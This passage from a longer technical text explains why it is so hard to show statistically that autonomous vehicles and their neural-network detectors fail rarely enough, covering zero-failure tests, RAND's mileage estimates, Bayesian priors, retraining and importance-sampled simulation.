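The guarantee also assumes that the car correctly detects where everyone is. The RSS paper relies on at least two independent subsystems for sensing, and says that about $10^5$ hours of recorded driving are then enough to support a rate of $10^{-9}$ fatalities per hour. If each subsystem fails in about one hour in 30,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in roughly one hour in $10^9$, which meets the target. If the failures had a correlation of 0.01, both would fail in about one hour in three million, some 300 times too often.

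### A fallback layer in San Francisco

Vitelli and colleagues tested a learned planner with a fallback on a real vehicle. The planner learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving. Software checked each path it proposed for physical feasibility, traffic violations, and likely collisions with other road users. If a path failed any check, the vehicle took the most similar path that passed, from a set of simple manoeuvres such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop.

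| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback layer prevented 95 per cent of collisions. It kept the number of collisions low even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, so most of the safety came from the layer's rules. In more than 150 miles of supervised driving in San Francisco, the vehicle relied on the layer for control 7.9 per cent of the time.

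At 30 miles an hour, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is about one every seven hours, or more than a million times a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The comparison is harsh because the simulation counted any approach within 5 centimetres as a collision, however harmless. Some of the remaining failures happened when the car was close to the lane boundary and an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Better rules might catch many of these, but for the system to meet the target without a better planner, the fallback layer could miss only about one collision in 27 million.

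### When the system knows that it is unsure

A monitor can track the network's uncertainty instead of the path, and slow or stop the vehicle when the uncertainty seems high. Rejecting the network's output in this way is called abstention. Suppose a detector is wrong on one image in 10,000, and nine tenths of its mistakes fall among the most uncertain 1 per cent of images. Abstaining on those images cuts its error rate to about $10^{-5}$, but at ten images a second it would abstain about once every ten seconds. A car on a motorway can't brake that often, though a freight train may be able to brake whenever its detectors disagree, as in the design by Peleska and colleagues.

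An uncertainty monitor also misses confident mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images of letters into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 in the most certain group and 0.45 or less in the most uncertain group. Wrong labels may explain part of this, since two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter both count as wrong. But comparing the networks would also miss any real mistakes in the most certain group.

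### When perception misses the object

The fallback layer's rules can only keep the car away from objects that the perception system reports. If perception misses a person lying in the road, the planner sets a path over that person, and the fallback layer finds the path legal, feasible and clear. The layer gives no redundancy against this error because it reads the same list of objects as the planner. SafetyNet's simulation results can't show how often this happens, because the simulated scenes came from recorded perception output and would also omit anyone perception had missed.

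A correct rule can also give the wrong answer when an object is detected but misplaced. The RSS paper gives the example of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car has to brake at 3 metres per second squared straight away, but if it is on the roadside, the car doesn't have to brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, so an error of about 3 per cent of the distance can stop the car from braking when it needs to.

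This limits how much rules can help the whole vehicle meet a target. Suppose that planning mistakes cause $10^{-5}$ harmful failures per hour and missed objects cause another $10^{-5}$. A rule layer that catches 95 per cent of the planning mistakes reduces the total from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.05 \times 10^{-5}$. Even a layer that caught every planning mistake would leave the total at $10^{-5}$, a hundred times a target of $10^{-7}$. To reduce it further, the developer would have to improve perception or add a sensor that fails at different times.

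## How can a very low failure rate be shown?

If driving is the only evidence, it takes about 300 million hours without a failure to show that a vehicle fails less than once in 100 million hours. A thousand vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year would need a century, and the developer could not change the software in that time. Evidence from the design and from simulation can shorten the test considerably, but only with added assumptions, which at rates this low can be as hard to check as the failure rate.

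### The zero-failure test

The calculation is the same as for the people with large umbrellas, with failures in place of umbrellas and hours in place of images. If a vehicle fails at a rate of $\epsilon$ per hour or more, and one hour has no influence on the next, it drives $n$ hours without a failure with a probability of at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. This is no higher than $\delta$, the accepted risk of passing such a vehicle, once

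$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3. A target of $10^{-7}$ failures per hour therefore requires 30 million hours without a failure, and $10^{-8}$ requires 300 million. The confidence level matters much less than the target. For $10^{-8}$, the requirement rises to 460 million hours at 99 per cent confidence and falls to 69 million at 50 per cent.

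If a vehicle completes a test at 95 per cent confidence without a failure, it means that a vehicle exactly at the permitted failure rate would have passed only 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the vehicle has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. Vehicles that are better than the limit can also fail the test. One that fails at half the permitted rate has a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent sure of passing, a developer needs a vehicle with a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

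Failures during the test don't rule out a pass, but they lengthen it. With $k$ failures, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-\epsilon n}\frac{(\epsilon n)^i}{i!} \le \delta.$$

| Failures in the test | Hours needed to show $10^{-8}$ per hour | Observed rate as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 0% |
| 1 | 470 million | 21% |
| 10 | 1.7 billion | 59% |
| 100 | 11.8 billion | 85% |

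The developer has to choose the permitted number of failures in advance. If the developer plans for none, observes one, and then extends the test to 470 million hours, a vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent, and further extensions raise it more.

### Proving that a vehicle is safer than human drivers

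The best-known application of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper starts from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles cause no more deaths per mile than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

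At that speed, the human death rate is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is much higher than some of the targets in safety standards. Showing that a system meets a target of $10^{-8}$ per hour would take 7.5 billion miles of driving.

Matching human drivers is also easier to show than beating them. Suppose the vehicles really cause 20 per cent fewer deaths. Over $n$ miles, the expected gap between their deaths and those of human drivers grows in proportion to $n$, while the random variation in the count grows as $\sqrt n$. The gap stands out clearly once

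$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ the vehicles' true rate. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. One is 1.645, for a 5 per cent risk of declaring an improvement that doesn't exist, and the other is 0.842, for a 20 per cent risk of missing one that does. The result is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred vehicles. An improvement of only 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles. Halving the death rate would be easier to prove, but would still take well over a billion.

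Injury rates take fewer miles to measure than death rates because injuries are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a driving model matches them, and 161 million miles can show a 20 per cent lower rate. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rates as exactly known, so all these mileages are too low. People don't report every injury, and the human death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a test lasting many years would compare the model with an outdated human rate.

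Researchers had made the general argument about software more than 20 years earlier. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods would need exorbitant amounts of testing, and that building in redundancy did not change this. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They called requirements this strict "ultra-high reliability". Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that the term means no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence on its own.

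Standards have not resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at level 4, its strictest level, but another part of the standard says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Test sets of images

Testing the pedestrian detector on stored images instead of by driving does not reduce the amount of evidence required. Under the earlier assumptions, a vehicle target of $10^{-7}$ per hour allowed about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ errors per image, so the detector would have to process $10^{12}$ images without an error. The fleet of a thousand vehicles would need ten years to record them, the same time it needs to drive 30 million hours. Counting critical situations also gives ten years, because the target of one miss in 100,000 requires 300,000 situations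 without a miss, and one arises every 100 hours of driving.

But a developer can stage critical situations on a test track. At ten minutes each, 300,000 staged encounters take 50,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. The result holds for real traffic only if the staged encounters resemble real ones in every way that affects the detector.

Images also carry less information than their number suggests, because neighbouring frames are so alike. If a set consists of encounters with $m$ images each, and $r$ is the correlation between errors on images of the same encounter, then $n$ images are worth about

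$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones for estimating an error rate. With 30 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, a million images are worth about 65,000. Recording at a higher frame rate adds images but hardly any evidence.

The way people collect images can do more damage than their similarity. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most image test sets are not random samples of anything, since their creators search the internet or take photographs until each class has enough. They use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

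$$\text{MSE} \approx \mathbb{E}[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-n}{n} \times \sigma^2.$$

$N$ is the number of images the detector could ever be given, $n$ is the number in the test set, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in whether the detector gets an image right. $\rho$ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the detector gets it right. In a random sample, $\rho^2$ is on average about $1/N$, so the expected squared error of the measured failure rate shrinks as $\sigma^2/n$. If the collectors even slightly favour images the detector gets right, the error no longer shrinks this way. With $\rho^2 = 0.01$, testing on half of all possible images is no better than testing on 100 random ones, and nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the test set alone. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random survey of ten.

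Their calculation is for a model that is right about half the time. A very accurate detector's measured error cannot be as far off in absolute terms, but it can still be off by enough to matter. Suppose a detector makes no errors by day and gets one image in 1,000 wrong at night. If a tenth of all driving happens at night but only 1 per cent of the test images were taken then, the test gives an error of $10^{-5}$ when the true error is $10^{-4}$. Collecting more images in the same proportions would make the developer more confident in the estimate, but it would still be about ten times too low.

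Random samples are sometimes possible. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year, which can represent that hospital's future X-rays if they don't change much. Similarly, a developer could save images at random moments from vehicles on the routes they will serve. This sample would be valid for those routes in similar seasons, but not for a new city.

Manufacturers shorten tests of physical parts by raising the heat or load until the parts fail, then calculating how long they would last in normal use. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that this method can work for a neural network, because the calculation requires knowing why the part fails. A network may fail for many interacting reasons, and a biased test set may not reveal them.

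### Counting what the developer already knows

The zero-failure test doesn't use anything the developer knew before testing, but Bayesian inference can. It starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. Choosing the prior is difficult because the answer depends heavily on it when the data contain few or no failures. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may contain optimistic assumptions that the developer never intended to make.

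*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2019 conference) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only one belief instead of a full prior distribution, for example "I am 90 per cent sure that the vehicle meets our engineering goal". Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

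Let $g$ be the engineering goal, $\theta$ the developer's belief that the vehicle meets it, and $\epsilon$ the rate to be shown, which is higher than $g$. If the test has no failures, the worst prior places only two bets. It puts a probability of $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $g$, the highest that still meets the goal, and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $\epsilon$, where a bad vehicle is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most $\epsilon$ is

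$$\frac{\theta e^{-gn}}{\theta e^{-gn} + (1-\theta)e^{-\epsilon n}}.$$

Setting this equal to $1-\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\frac{1-\theta}{\theta} + \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\epsilon - g}.$$

In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, $\epsilon$ is the human rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile and the goal is one hundredth of that. For a developer who is 90 per cent sure of having met the goal, the numerator is $-2.20 + 2.94 = 0.75$ (after rounding), which gives 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. A developer who is 50 per cent sure needs 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

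A developer who started out 95 per cent sure would need no test miles, because that belief would already give the required confidence. The case for safety therefore depends on the prior rather than the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means, without machine learning. A record of how often similarly verified systems had faults could then justify a value for the prior. Bensalem and colleagues consider ultra-high reliability possible for conventional software, which can be checked against a specification, but unlikely for trained models, which have none. A stopping system also still needs a signal to stop, so it too would fail if no sensor detected a person.

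One death can undo the advantage. The worst prior then becomes one in which a vehicle that meets the goal is nearly perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet it. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at $10^{-15}$ per mile, to allow for events such as a burst tyre on a motorway. By their formula, the developer who needed 69 million miles now needs about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary test's requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million.

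The gain is limited even without a death. For a target of $10^{-8}$ per hour, a goal of $10^{-10}$ and a 90 per cent prior belief that the vehicle meets the goal, the formula gives 75 million hours, or 25 years for the fleet of a thousand. No number of clean hours can show a rate below the goal, because the developer has stated no belief about how far below it the vehicle might be. Zhao and colleagues say that finding evidence for a strong enough prior is still an unsolved problem at the reliability now wanted for vehicles. The method is more useful for looser targets. With a goal of $10^{-4}$ failures per mile and a 90 per cent belief in it, showing a rate of $10^{-3}$ takes fewer than 1,000 clean miles, compared with about 3,000 in the ordinary test.

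### A retrained model is a new system

All these tests assume that the vehicle stays the same, but developers retrain their models regularly, and every parameter may change each time. A new version can fix known faults and introduce others that engineers haven't noticed. If the fleet of a thousand vehicles receives a new version every three months, each version drives 750,000 hours. Driving that long without a failure supports a rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is 400 times a target of $10^{-8}$, no matter how many years the company's earlier versions have driven.

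To count the old version's record, the developer needs an argument that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how the strength of that argument affects the number of miles the new version must drive. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, exactly enough for the developer with the 90 per cent prior. If the developer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the developer is 99 per cent certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if 80 per cent certain, about 170 million.

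The last figure is more than the old version needed from the start, because the old version began with 90 per cent confidence that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers. The new version has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. A longer record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one, because it makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good, which under the worst prior leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

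For a detector, the developer can look for such changes directly. Every new mistake is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, so

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{old}} + P(\text{new version wrong, old version right}).$$

If the new version makes an error that the old one didn't, the two versions disagree, so the developer can run both on the same recorded situations and have people check only the disagreements. With 300,000 recorded critical situations and a disagreement in one of every 1,000, people would check about 300. If the new version is right in all of them, the added error is below $10^{-5}$ with 95 per cent confidence. The developer can reuse the recordings for the next version, as long as they aren't used for training or for choosing between candidates. This method doesn't work for a planner, because a different decision changes what happens afterwards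 and the recording no longer applies.

A falling failure rate over many software versions is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight models of software improvement to 51 months of data from the driverless-car company Waymo on disengagements, events in which control passes from the software to the human test driver. Once corrected for bias in their past predictions, most of the models gave a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but if the latest software change made the vehicle much more dangerous, the trend would not reflect this until the next failure. Butler and Finelli had already found that using models of this kind still requires excessive testing.

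### Making rare events common in simulation

A simulator can simulate far more miles than a fleet can drive, but plain simulation has the same statistical problem as driving. If a crash has a probability of $\mu$ per run, then $N$ runs estimate it with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$. Measuring a probability of $10^{-6}$ to within 1 per cent takes $10^{10}$ runs.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in a million and the car hits one in every 100 such people. The crash probability is $10^{-8}$ per trip, so plain simulation needs about a hundred million trips to produce one crash. Now let the simulator make someone step out on half of all trips. A thousand trips produce about five crashes. Each of them is half a million times more frequent than it should be, so it counts as only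 $2 \times 10^{-6}$ of a crash, and the estimate is

$$\frac{5 \times 2\times10^{-6}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-8}.$$

If $p(\tau)$ is the real probability of a sequence of events $\tau$ and $q(\tau)$ is its probability in the altered simulator, each crash has the weight $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$. The estimated crash rate is right on average for any $q$ that can produce every kind of crash, but it can vary greatly if $q$ favours crashes that would hardly ever happen.

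In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) applied this to a car that follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the car in front does. They replaced the car's detector with a perception error model because simulated camera images look too artificial to test a real detector. The model is a small network that estimates the probability that the real detector would see a vehicle, given 14 facts such as the vehicle's type, its position and how much of it is hidden. They trained it on the detector's results for about 37,500 objects in the KITTI dataset of street scenes.

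The simulator then learned which misses lead to a crash. In each of ten rounds, it ran 100 simulations, selected the most dangerous ones, and adjusted its probabilities to make similar runs more likely. By the end, the adjusted model detected the car in front almost as reliably as the original at long distances, but missed it more and more often as the gap closed.

| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
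|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detector misses half of all frames | 77 of 100 | $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$ |
| Learned misses | 52 of 100 | $5.0 \times 10^{-15}$ |

A poor choice of $q$ can give a very misleading estimate, as the second row shows. That $q$ produced the most crashes, but through sequences of misses so improbable that its estimate was more than 30 orders of magnitude below the learned one. The learned estimate can't be checked against a true value, because plain simulation would take too long to find one.

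The learned estimate also treats misses in successive frames as independent once the 14 facts are known, although a real detector tends to miss the same object repeatedly. If one car in a million has a shape or paint that the detector never recognises, the probability of a crash is at least $10^{-6}$, 200 million times the learned estimate. The 14 facts also leave out weather and time of day, as the researchers acknowledge. The model predicted the detector's misses only modestly better than a constant guess.

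In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made the surrounding traffic more dangerous instead. They trained simulated cars to drive normally almost all the time and to choose the moments when a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, would reveal most about the vehicle under test. 99.3 per cent of the simulated steps in one experiment were not critical, and removing them let the network learn from those that were. This applies the same research group's argument about the curse of rarity, which concerned training a driving model, to training the cars that test one.

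On a simulated two-lane motorway, the crash rate rose from $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ per test in normal traffic to $3.2 \times 10^{-3}$ in the hostile version. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test. Reaching a 30 per cent margin of error took 190 million tests in normal traffic and about 91,000 in the hostile version, 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar on a model of a German roundabout, and across all their experiments Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also drove a real car on two test tracks among simulated traffic. Because a real camera cannot see simulated vehicles, the car's perception of other vehicles would need a separate test.

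If a speed-up of 2,100 applied to the zero-failure test, 300 million hours would shrink to about 140,000, and many computers could share them. But Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased in the sense that its average equals that of the simulated normal traffic. It need not equal the crash rate on a real road, which is

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{simulated situations}} + \lambda_{\text{everything else}}.$$

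Simulation estimates only the first term. The second term covers whatever nobody thought to model. Showing by driving that it is below $10^{-8}$ per hour still takes 300 million hours.

The first term also depends on realism. The weights use the real frequency of each manoeuvre, so if drivers cut in three times as often as the simulator assumes, and cut-ins cause most of the crashes, the estimate is about three times too low. Developers can manage this error for common manoeuvres by measuring their frequency in ordinary traffic. This is much harder for the unusual combinations that a target of $10^{-8}$ depends on.

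### What the road record can support

Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode between 2009 and 2015. According to Kalra and Paddock, it was involved in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which caused a death. That injury rate is twice the rate that human drivers report, but with only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the human rate to six times it. Zhao and colleagues report that by August 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

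Fleets have driven further since then, and the zero-failure formula gives the lowest death rate that could be shown from any given number of miles. The table assumes 95 per cent confidence, no deaths, and an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

| Miles without a death | Rate supported per mile | Rate supported per hour | Compared with human drivers in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 210 times as high |
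| 20 million | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 14 times as high |
| 100 million | $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.7 times as high |
| 275 million | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | equal |
| 750 million | $4.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | about a third |
| 7.5 billion | $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | about a twenty-seventh |

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles therefore cannot show that it matches human drivers on deaths, even if it has had none. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million, and fatal crashes do happen, as one did with an Uber test vehicle in Arizona. But if a fleet really halves the human injury rate, about 25 million miles are usually enough to show it.

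Such comparisons must count injuries the same way for human drivers and for the fleet. The human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles includes only reported injuries, and Kalra and Paddock estimate the true rate at about 103. A company that reports every injury and has 90 per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second. Driving conditions must also match, because a fleet that avoids snow or motorways faces different risks from the average driver.

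The miles must also be driven without human help. In the early test fleets, trained drivers almost always sat ready to take over, so the record partly measured their alertness. The same is true of the 10 billion miles that owners have driven with Tesla's supervised system. A total that large could support a rate close to $10^{-8}$ per hour if the formula applied, but it doesn't, because each car had a driver who was supposed to prevent the failures that the test would count.

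Disengagements are frequent enough to measure, but most would not have ended in a crash, so they don't solve this problem. Feng and colleagues compare about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ disengagements per mile for the best vehicles in California's 2021 reports with $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ crashes per mile for human drivers, and conclude that automated vehicles were still well behind. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, partly because doing so rewards companies for intervening less. A better system may also make its test drivers less attentive, so they fail to intervene when they should.

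Even a long driverless record measures the whole vehicle, including its sensors, rules and fallback systems, and usually combines many software versions. For example, 100 million miles without hitting a pedestrian would support a collision rate of at most $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. If someone steps out in front of a vehicle once every 100 hours, the vehicle as a whole fails in at most 7.5 of every 100,000 such situations. But if a radar, an alert pedestrian or another driver prevents 99 of every 100 collisions that the camera's detector would have caused, the detector could miss one person in 130 and the fleet could still have the same record.
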